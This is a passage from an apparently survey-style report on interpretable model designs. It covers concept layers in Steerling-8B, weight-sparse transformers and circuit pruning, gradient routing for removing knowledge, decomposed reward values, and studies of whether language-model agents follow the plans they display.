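| Fit between concepts and names (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss is less impressive than it looks because it averages over all 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any one chunk. If each chunk has about eight concepts, a model that gave every concept the same low probability regardless of the text would also score about 0.002. The independence loss got worse with instruction training, which means the named and unnamed parts overlapped more.

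Mistral gave the scores in the last row by comparing each concept's name with the tokens that its direction promotes most. A score of 4 means most of the tokens fit, and 3 means there are significant exceptions. Mistral also wrote the names, so it would be useful for people to check the scores.

Concept contribution is the share of a logit that comes from concepts instead of the residual, ignoring signs. In the "nurse" example it is (2.75 + 0.60) / 3.65, or 92%. The measure counts named and unnamed concepts together. If the named concepts had contributed 0.35 and the unnamed ones 3.00, the result would still be 92%, but the report would explain very little. Steerling-8B scored 0.876 after the further run, so named concepts supply at most about 88% of a typical logit. The score sets no minimum, and because the model has three unnamed concepts for every named one, the true share could be much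 lower.

Barbiero and colleagues examined Steerling-8B from outside, but their result doesn't settle this either, because they left the unnamed concepts out of their calculation. About 500 of the named concepts accounted for almost all of the remaining dependence. That is more than the limit of 32 per position, which suggests that they tested a version or setting without the limit. Keeping only the 16 most active concepts gave a list short enough for a person to read, unlike one of 500, but it made the predictions worse.

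### What the concept layer costs

To measure how the concept layer affects language ability, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it. Some were diffusion models and others were standard models that write from left to right. Training the small models with the layer took between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²², so the experiments span more than three orders of magnitude of training compute.

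For each type of model, the researchers found the lowest loss at each level of computation and fitted the curve

loss = a × computation^(−b)

A larger b means the loss falls faster as computation increases. For the left-to-right models, b was 0.060 without the concept layer and 0.070 with it, so ten times more computation cut the loss by 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For the diffusion models, b was 0.053 and 0.072, so the loss fell by 11% and 15%. The researchers describe the layer's effect as a small, fixed offset to these exponents. The evidence supports their main claim that the layer's harm to performance doesn't grow with scale, at least over this range.

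However, the researchers acknowledge that models with concepts will probably improve more slowly at larger sizes than this trend suggests. The list of concepts is the same length in every model, so the concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks as models grow, which makes the early improvement steeper.

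A more flexible curve, fitted only to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was worse, at 2.72, but the prediction was close given that Steerling-8B used about 250 times more computation than the largest small model.

Only the small models were compared with and without concepts. Steerling-8B was instead compared with other developers' models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times more computation. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% lower than the 57.8% average of six such models. Those six ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, 26% lower than the 45.4% average of five other models. The claim that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of its peers therefore applies only to the version without instruction training.

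These gaps have several possible causes. Steerling-8B was trained on less data, with little mathematics or code in the main run. Its developers also blanked out too much of the text towards the end of that run, which reduced its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 29.8%. The further run raised the score to 46.4%. Nobody can tell from these comparisons how much of the remaining gap is due to the concept layer.

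Removing the residual would make the reports more complete, but in a test on a smaller model, it lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, from about 36% to 31%. Even a large set of unnamed concepts couldn't fully replace the residual.

### Five designs compared

Barbiero and colleagues compared five small models, including the strict bottleneck with 623 concepts. All were based on GPT-2 and trained on the same stories.

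| Design | What reaches the output besides named concepts | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Everything | Lowest | Has no named concepts |
| Strict bottleneck | Nothing | Over ten times higher | Strongest |
| Free side channel | Anything useful | Fairly close to the ordinary model | About a third of the strict bottleneck's |
| Steerling-like | An unnamed part trained not to repeat the concepts | Fairly close to the ordinary model | Weakest |
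| Isolated residual | Corrections to the concepts' predictions | Closest to the ordinary model | About two thirds of the strict bottleneck's |

The isolated residual is their own proposal. The concept part learns to predict tokens by itself, and a second part, the residual, learns to correct its mistakes. Training stops these corrections from changing the concept part. Suppose the concepts give "nurse" a logit of 2.0 and the residual adds 1.5. A user who switches the residual off gets the 2.0 that the concept part would have given if it had trained alone. Training also encourages the full model to respond to a changed concept as the concept part does. If removing "hospital care" lowers the concept part's logit from 2.0 to 0.5, the total should fall from 3.5 to 2.0.

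The Steerling-like model's low score may be partly due to the test. The researchers changed the concept activations directly in the other designs, but in this one they added concept directions in early layers, as Steerling-8B does. When they measured the probability of words related to a group of concepts, the Steerling-like model showed the sharpest contrast between suppressing and amplifying the group. Suppressing it reduced the probability almost to zero, and amplifying it raised the probability to about the strict bottleneck's level.

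All four designs with concepts also recognised the concepts accurately in new text, so a side channel didn't make the labels less reliable.

Barbiero and colleagues' results support the claim that a model can write well and still respond predictably when someone changes its concepts. They don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. With its residual switched off, the model did about as poorly as the strict bottleneck, so most of its fluency came from the residual, which nobody can read. A trade-off therefore remains, because the model writes better than the strict bottleneck but its concepts explain less of its writing.

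### What this implies for larger models

The size of the concept layer is unlikely to be an obstacle. If the list of concepts is fixed, the layer grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the rest of the model grows much faster. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the layer would make up less than 1% of a model as large as today's leading ones.

That estimate assumes that 33,732 concepts would still be enough, but the researchers hope to reach millions. Each named concept requires two lists of numbers, each as long as the hidden state. In a model as wide as Steerling-8B, a million named concepts would need 2 × 4,096 × 1,000,000 parameters, or about 8.2 billion, as many as the whole model has now. A much larger model could accommodate these parameters, but someone would also have to check the names.

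Predictions about language ability are less certain. For diffusion models with concepts, the fitted curve gives an estimated loss of 1.94 with unlimited data and parameters, and the 90% interval runs from about 0.14 to 2.47. That interval is wide enough to allow very different outcomes at a hundred or a thousand times Steerling-8B's scale. The result makes it reasonable to train a larger model of this kind, but doesn't show that one would match the leading models.

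A larger model would also need concepts of a different kind. Most of the Atlas concepts are topics, and a list of topics can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Shani points out that explicit concepts don't automatically combine according to reusable rules, and warns that fixing them too early may erase distinctions a model would otherwise learn. Steerling-8B can show that "hospital care" raised the logit for "nurse", but when a model plans a treatment or writes a program, people will also want to know how it got from one step to the next. The concept layer doesn't show this because it reads only the final hidden state.

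## Can a model's wiring be made simple enough to trace?

Some researchers work on the connections inside a model to learn how it gets from one step to the next. One approach is to train a model with so few connections that a person can follow them from input to output. Another is to control which parts of the model learn from which data. With either approach, people still have to work out what the parts compute.

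### Keeping most weights at zero

Leading language models are transformers. At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, whose entries are called channels, and each layer reads from this list and adds to it. Its MLP layers contain neurons that work on one position at a time, while its attention layers copy information from earlier positions to later ones. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, almost no weight is exactly zero, so a neuron in a model with 2,048 channels reads from and writes to all 2,048.

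In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each layer's tables, ignoring signs, and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two, a table holding 0.9, −0.7, 0.1 and −0.05 would keep only the first two. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The limit tightens gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

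With so few connections, a neuron can't read a concept spread over hundreds of channels, which pushes the model towards keeping each concept in one place. The researchers also limited non-zero activations to about one in four and added a dense table of which token tends to follow which. The table is easy to understand, and with it the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs.

### Finding the circuit for one task

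Even a sparse model has far too many connections to read in full, so the researchers looked for the circuit behind one behaviour at a time. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of Python code. In one task, the model chooses whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark.

They then gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the running list. A node that is off stays frozen at its average activation over the training data. An automatic search sets the switches to minimise

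task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets how much a small circuit matters. The search looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The researchers call this search pruning, and they measure a circuit by its edges, the non-zero weights that connect its nodes.

Freezing the nodes outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient, since the model must then do the task with the circuit alone. To test whether the circuit is necessary, the researchers froze its nodes and left everything else running. The model did much worse on the task.

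At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Allowing fewer non-zero weights made the circuits smaller still but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions. It has more possible positions for those weights and fewer connections per neuron.

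### How a model closes a quotation mark

Suppose the code so far is print('hello. The model treats (' as one token and (" as another, and it has to remember which of them it saw. The researchers traced how it does this:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron has connections from both opening tokens and is positive for either. It detects that a quotation has started.
2. A second neuron in that layer is positive for (" and negative for ('. It records the type of quotation mark.
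3. In layer 10, an attention head (a unit that decides which earlier positions to copy from) compares a number at the current position, the query, with a number at each earlier position, the key. The key comes from the first neuron, so the head attends mainly to the opening quotation mark.
4. The head copies a third number, the value, from that position. The value comes from the second neuron, and it raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

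In an example with invented numbers, the query is 5, and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at three other tokens. The head then puts e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or 98%, of its attention on the opening mark. If the value there is −1, the head passes about −0.98 to the current position. Output weights of −3 for the single mark and 3 for the double mark turn this into logits of about 2.9 and −2.9, so the model chooses the single mark with a probability of 99.7%. Changing the value from −1 to 1 would reverse the choice.

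The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers are hopeful that someone could find it without knowing the task in advance.

A second circuit better tested whether the researchers had understood the model. It determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention channel detects opening brackets and averages the result over the text so far, and a later head makes the model output two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 80 tokens only 0.025. The researchers therefore predicted that in a long list, the model would output one closing bracket when two were needed. Both the circuit and the full model made this mistake, as did similarly capable dense models.

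These are favourable examples. The researchers chose them because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit would probably be hard to find without knowing the task. Some nodes in the quotation circuit also respond to other things in the training data.

### A small circuit can still be the wrong one

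*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on children's stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits for most tasks, though the difference was slight on the task of telling questions from statements. Drori then checked whether the circuits worked the way the full models did.

One check tested pruning on a nonsense task, in which the pruned model had to follow "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and "when leo went to the woods," with "is". The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes. Evidently, pruning can create a behaviour from nodes that serve other purposes by choosing which nodes to remove.

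Another task was to predict the pronoun at the end of sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned only on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

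Some nodes also changed meaning. One neuron responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one, so a person who labelled it from the pruned circuit would be wrong about what it does in the full model.

Drori set removed nodes to zero rather than to their average because this gave smaller circuits, but suspects that using averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 100 nodes. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. Leo Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, which requires any two activations with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable.

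A commenter on Drori's post suggests testing a circuit by letting an adversary choose which of the unneeded nodes to remove to make it fail. A circuit that depends on a lucky combination of removals would fail this test. The bracket circuit has stronger support than most because it correctly predicted how the full model would fail on new inputs.

### Bridges to an existing model

Someone who already has a dense model may want to understand that model instead of replacing it. Leo Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, connected by translators called bridges. Before each attention or MLP layer, one half of a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts the sparse model's activations back into the dense model's.

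Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards combinations of the two models whose final prediction matches what the dense model would have given alone. For example, the dense model might run the first three layers, a bridge might translate the result, and the sparse model might run the remaining layers.

A researcher can then find a readable channel in the sparse model and use it to edit the dense one:

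change in dense activations = strength × (desired value − current value) × bridge weights

Suppose the channel for quotation mark type has a value of 1 and the researcher wants to change it to −1. If its bridge weights to two dense channels are 0.3 and −0.1, then at full strength the edit changes the dense channels by −0.6 and 0.2. In the real experiment, an edit of this kind sharply raised a four-layer dense model's probability of choosing a single quotation mark. A second edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

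The researchers call these results preliminary. The edits show that people can use a sparse model to influence a dense one, at least for two simple behaviours, but not that the dense model reaches its answer by the same steps.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers look for a circuit by first choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead asked whether a short rule can predict, across all the text a model might see, when a single weight matters.

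They set one weight to zero, found the positions where the predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 rules describing those positions. Each rule is a short program that checks the nearby tokens. To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

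They then restored the weight only where the rule does not apply, measured the same quantity again, and called it the inverse. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions.

Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead gives 2.3408, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, and the rule passes. One real weight in OpenAI's model mattered only at the words "import" and "from", with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0.

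The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed on new text, first in a single check and then in a stricter test over ten separate samples.

| Model | Single check | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that Drori's models couple a sparse core to a dense output layer. Drori's post doesn't mention such a layer. It describes sparse models trained alongside a separate dense model, with bridges between them.

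Changing which language model wrote the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same. So the evidence that sparsity makes single weights easier to explain is good, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Even in the best model, most non-zero weights failed. Some may depend on things that a check of nearby tokens can't capture, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

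A passing rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight contributes. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and each of its nine incoming weights has its own rule, including rules for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Someone would still have to find out what the model uses that neuron for.

### The cost of sparse training

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation, for both training and use, than dense models of similar ability. The zero weights save little because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion by other means. Training also has to calculate updates for the weights that are currently zero, in case any of them become nonzero again.

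Leo Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They expect that nobody will be able to train a leading model this way, and hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. In a later forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that the team accepts the method's "terrible cost" because it makes the circuits so clean. The sparse models that Drori trained in 2026 were much smaller, with at most 1.3 million non-zero weights.

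Researchers have more recently looked for a kind of sparsity that takes less compute. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) left the weights dense but let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the next word. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

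Across 35 models, the loss closely followed

loss = 1.696 × width^(−0.038) × active neurons^(−0.015)

where width is the number of neurons per channel. Cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 therefore requires only about 2.3 times more neurons to keep the loss the same. That is encouraging, but the models were tiny and learned only from children's stories. The circuits also explain single predictions instead of whole tasks, and they leave out the attention layers, which stayed dense.

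Retraining may not always be necessary either. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. They used the neurons directly to trace circuits.

### Networks of experts

Many large models already leave most of their neurons unused when processing a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer is divided into separate blocks called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. If the router gives four experts scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.25 and the model uses two at a time, only the second and fourth process the token. Anyone can record this choice, but it is useful to a person only if each expert has a recognisable function.

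The survey of built-in designs by Yutong Gao and colleagues includes two models whose wiring is meant to be simple enough to trace. MONET (2024) uses a very large number of small experts so that each can specialise narrowly. MoE-X (2025) favours experts in which few neurons are active. Nobody assigns the experts' specialities in advance, so people have to discover them by looking at the text each expert processes.

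Ordinary experts may already specialise to a useful degree. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that they often specialise in fine-grained linguistic or semantic operations, and less often in broad subjects such as medicine. This fits with an objection in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) that routers trained without labels don't reliably separate subjects. For example, a hospital that wanted to switch off all of a model's knowledge of drug synthesis couldn't count on finding it in one expert.

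### Choosing where a model learns something

Gradient routing lets developers assign the jobs themselves. Training normally lets every example adjust every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these adjustments according to the example. In the simplest case,

adjustment of part v by example i = α × usual adjustment

where α is 1 if the developers want that part to learn from that example and 0 if they don't. The model still makes its predictions in the usual way, with all of its parts.

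In one experiment, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text. Wherever the next word was "California", they let only one channel in layers 6 to 18 learn from it. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that channel were versions of "California", followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento. Adding a single number to the channel made the model write about California.

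The channel is a strong form of inspection handle because the developers chose its location and could roughly predict what it would do. But it also absorbed related words that nobody had routed there, so the label "California" is too narrow. A report that treated the channel's activation as evidence of California would be wrong for a passage about Oregon.

The same absorption is an advantage when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge. Roland and colleagues gave an 800-million-parameter model a large shared core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each layer's output is

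core + m₁ × virology + m₂ × cybersecurity + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. A virology text always trains the virology module, but it trains the core only half of the time. When the developers later switch the module off, most of what the model learned specifically about virology goes with it.

To test this with imperfect labels, the researchers hid the labels on half of the training data. They measured how much of each removed subject remained by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. This was 60% for the modular model and 85% for filtered models, which were trained without the labelled texts on that subject. Even perfect removal would not bring either figure to zero, because general knowledge of English also helps to predict a virology paper. The modular model probably did better because the unlabelled virology texts mostly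 trained the module that already specialised in virology, while the filtered models learned from those texts with all their weights.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared designing a removable part with editing a finished model. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, confined its knowledge of biology to chosen parts, and then deleted those parts. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training to relearn biology, compared with only 13 million for a model whose knowledge of biology had been suppressed after training. This design took about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability, a tiny amount next to the extra computation that sparse weights require.

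Gradient routing has also worked on much larger models. Roland and colleagues tested it on models with up to 5 billion parameters, and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extended it to 32 billion when further training existing models. But it gives much less detail than a circuit. A developer can report that the virology module is off, which matters to someone deciding whether to release the model, but can't use the module to explain how the model reached an answer. Roland and colleagues also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one.

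### From a circuit to a report

Suppose an engineer traced the part of the hospital's bed allocator that estimates flu. The trace might run from the words of a laboratory result, through two neurons and an attention head, to the flu logit. In Rasmussen's hierarchy, this trace describes physical function. It would need several further pieces of work before it could help the ward manager make a decision.

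Someone would first have to name each node and check that the name holds for every kind of patient, because a neuron that represents "positive flu test" in one ward's records may represent something else in another's. They would then have to combine the nodes into a step a person would recognise, such as "counts any positive test as current". Finally, they would have to connect that step to the hospital's purpose, with an explanation such as "This room may be empty because the forecast is using last week's test results."

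A trace could reveal this fault where a list of concepts might not. The list would give "positive flu test" as the reason whether the test was from today or last week. Someone reading the connections might notice that the test result reaches the flu logit but its date does not. Pruning could have removed the date's route, though, so the engineer would need to change the dates in the full model's input and see whether the flu logit moved.

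A model's high-level goals and principles would be harder to trace. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's 2025 forum post about the sparse models, pointed out that the circuitry for them presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Leo Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people will need AI systems to help read them, and they accept that some behaviour may have no simple description. They suggest training a sparse model with bridges only on a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

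Better automatic labels would make large circuits easier to read, but people would still have to compare what the labels describe with the system's purpose.

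## How can an agent explain its choices by its goals?

A circuit can show how a model got from one step to the next, but people who work with a robot or a software agent are more likely to ask what it is trying to achieve. If a delivery robot takes the path through the park instead of the main road, its operator will want to know which goals this choice serves and which it sacrifices. Some agents choose by adding up a separate score for each goal, so the answer is already part of the computation.

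### A separate value for each goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after each action. It learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as usual, with later rewards counting slightly less. It then picks the action with the highest value. If a robot's estimates are −16 for the park and −19 for the main road, its operator can tell that it will go through the park, but not why.

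Designers often build a reward by adding up several things they care about, then give the agent only the total. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, gave the agent the parts as well. The agent learns a value for each named part c, and the sum decides the action:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

To compare two actions, the researchers subtract their values part by part:

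Δ_c = Q_c(s, chosen action) − Q_c(s, other action)

| Goal | Park | Main road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −2 | −8 | +6 |
| Battery | −5 | −6 | +1 |
| Speed | −9 | −5 | −4 |
| Total | −16 | −19 | +3 |

The operator also needs to know what a point is worth. If the designers set the penalty for a collision at 100 points, a difference of 6 points means roughly six fewer collisions per 100 trips. Without that figure, the operator can't tell from "+6 for safety" whether the delay is worthwhile.

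Because the robot chooses by comparing sums, the operator can work out how a change of priorities would affect its choice. If safety counts w times as much as before, the difference becomes 6w + 1 − 4, so the robot prefers the park as long as w is above 0.5. This prediction is exact if the new weight applies only to this choice. If the operator keeps the new weight for the whole trip, the robot will also behave differently at later junctions, and the old values were calculated on the assumption that it wouldn't.

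### Learning values that match the behaviour

The values explain the robot's choices only if they describe what it will really do next. After each step, the method moves the estimate for each part towards

reward for part c + γ × Q_c(next situation, a⁺)

where γ is the discount on later rewards (0.99 in the experiments) and a⁺ is the action with the highest total value in the next situation. Every part uses the same a⁺.

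In an earlier method, HRA, each part of the agent valued an action as if the agent would next do what was best for that part. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The treasure was worth 15 points but ended the game, and there was gold worth 10 elsewhere. Ignoring the discount, walking into the wall looked as if it was worth about 25 points, because the treasure part counted 15 for taking the treasure next and the gold part counted 10 for going to the gold instead. After hitting the wall, the agent faced the same choice again.

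Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that with a shared a⁺, each part's value converges to the correct one. The proof applies to agents that keep trying every action in every situation and store a separate number for each combination. It doesn't cover neural networks, but in the grid world, which was small enough to calculate the correct values exactly, the networks' estimates ended up very close to them.

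### The smallest sufficient explanation

Three differences are easy to read, but some rewards have more than ten parts. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the advantages needed to outweigh all the disadvantages. For the park route:

1. Add up the disadvantages. Speed is the only one, so the total is 4.
2. Take the advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that total. Safety is enough by itself, since 6 is more than 4.
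3. Find the disadvantages that make all of these advantages necessary. To do this, leave out the smallest advantage chosen in step 2, which here leaves 0, and take the fewest disadvantages whose sum exceeds what is left. Speed does.

The report is then "The park is slower, but its greater safety outweighs that." It leaves out the battery because the robot would have made the same choice without considering it.

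The third step matters more in longer lists. Suppose the differences are +6 for safety, +3 for battery, −7 for speed and −1 for noise. The disadvantages total 8, so the explanation must include both safety and battery, which total 9. Without battery, the advantages would total only 6, less than the 7 for speed alone. The report therefore mentions safety, battery and speed, but not noise.

The short report explains the robot's preference, but it may not be enough for someone with different priorities. The robot prefers its route by only one point. A resident who cares three times as much about noise would prefer the other route, but the short report wouldn't mention noise. An interface should therefore let people open the full list.

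Juozapaitis and colleagues tried these explanations on a simulated moon lander whose reward had eight parts. Four were shaping rewards, which designers add to speed up learning, such as points for being close to the landing pad. The explanations showed that the shaping rewards governed almost every decision. Even near the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the sufficient reasons were velocity and distance to the pad. The lander was landing safely, so this couldn't be seen from its landings. When the lander was trained with HRA, the separate values also revealed a training error, because some parts that could only be penalties had large positive values.

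These are case studies by experts looking at their own agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested with 124 people whether charts of the separate values help non-experts understand an agent. Later researchers have mostly combined the charts with other kinds of explanation, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### Why this plan and not that one?

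A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, using an explicit list of what each action requires and changes. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three planning problems and collected 168 questions. About 90% were about why the plan did one thing and not another. The most common question was why the plan included a particular action at all.

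When a user suggests an alternative, the system turns the suggestion into a constraint, has the planner solve the problem again, and shows the two plans for comparison. The user can then accept either plan or ask another question.

In one example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets. The original plan takes 20.003 time units, and Jerry carries both pallets. A user notices that Tom passes the second pallet and asks why he doesn't load it. The system adds "Tom has loaded the second pallet" to the planner's goals, and the new plan takes 23.502 time units. The timetable shows that the new plan takes longer because Tom has to prepare the destination shelf before picking anything up, so he goes there and back first. Meanwhile, Jerry waits about 11 time units with the other pallet, because its destination is the spot where Tom is loading and only one robot fits there.

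A planner can also obey the constraint without doing what the user intended. When a user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner adds that action to a plan that never uses the shelf. Krarup and colleagues describe a stricter constraint that requires the suggested action to contribute to a goal.

The accuracy of the comparison depends on how well the planner searches. If the planner misses a good way to carry out the user's idea, the idea will look worse than it is. But if the user's alternative turns out better, the user has improved the plan.

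The method would also suit the delivery robot. Its operator could require the main road, let the robot plan the rest of the trip, and compare the two trips goal by goal. The comparison would also show what the robot would do on each route.

### Plans that people can edit

Agents built on language models usually have neither a reward split into named parts nor an explicit list of what each action does. But they can write a plan in ordinary language, and several systems let people change that plan.

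Magentic-UI, an agent developed at Microsoft Research (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), browses the web, writes code and handles files. It shows a numbered plan that the user can edit and must accept before work starts. During the task it records each action under the step it belongs to, so the log is organised by purpose. The user can pause the agent at any time or take over its browser, and the agent asks for approval before risky actions.

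The researchers measured the effect of human help on 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, using a language model to play the user. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone, 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, and 51.9% with one that had extra information about each task.

These gains show that the agent can use good advice, but not that displaying a plan improves results. The extra information included a human-written plan for each task, and the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. When 12 real people tried the system, many found the plans easy to edit, but three complained that the agent had not adopted their changes.

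*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that draws the system's plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask with its inputs, outputs and log, and arrows show which results it needs from other subtasks. Thirteen people repaired faulty plans with two versions of the tool. The more advanced version let them merge or split boxes and ask a language model to rewrite only a selected part. These features reduced some of the effort, but people made slightly better plans without them. Participants also checked intermediate results less carefully as they tired.

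A separate test helps explain why local rewriting was difficult. A language model revised faulty plans for arithmetic problems according to written feedback. When it rewrote the whole plan, 84% of the revised plans gave the right answer, compared with 54.5% when it saw and rewrote only the selected part. In local rewriting, the rest of the plan stayed the same, as a user would want, but the new part often didn't fit it. Showing the model the whole plan while it rewrote the part raised the success rate for local rewriting to 65.7%.

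*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found that users' edits improved flawed plans but made some good ones worse. Users helped more consistently when they were involved while the agent carried out the plan. A good plan may reduce how often people need to step in. In *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), a test of long programming tasks, the agent Claude Code needed human help 2.1 times per task when it had a plan in advance and 2.4 times when it didn't.

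### Does the agent follow the plan it shows?

An editable plan helps people inspect an agent only if changing the plan changes what the agent does. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, tested this with pairs of plans that differed only in which piece of information, A or B, the agent should look up first. In simulated customer service for a shop, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first, and in 0.3% when the plan put B first. With no plan, it looked up A first in 84.9% of runs.

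Swapping the priorities changed the agent's choice by 91 points, while deleting the A-first plan changed it by 6. Someone who had only deleted the plan might have concluded that the agent ignored it. Across the two models and three types of task in this experiment, swapping the A-first plan for the B-first plan changed the choice by 67 to 99 points.

This is strong evidence that the plans control the next action, but they did not reliably help the agents finish the job. Having a plan changed success rates by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points compared with having none. The agents received the plans as instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent keeps to its own plan over a long task.

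*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three language models followed their own plans on web, coding and simulated household tasks. Each model wrote a plan and then chose one action at a time with the plan in view. The share of runs that completed the planned steps in order ranged from 12% to 68%, depending on the model and the tasks. For plans of more than ten steps, it was never above 33%. The measure is strict, since a run counts as a failure if it skips a single step, even one that has become unnecessary.

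Coding agents show a similar pattern. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of an agent whose standard plan was to find the fault, reproduce it, fix it and test the fix. Some models followed this order closely, while others often skipped steps. The agent fixed more faults with the standard plan than without it. Repeating the plan every five steps helped further, but the agent did worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

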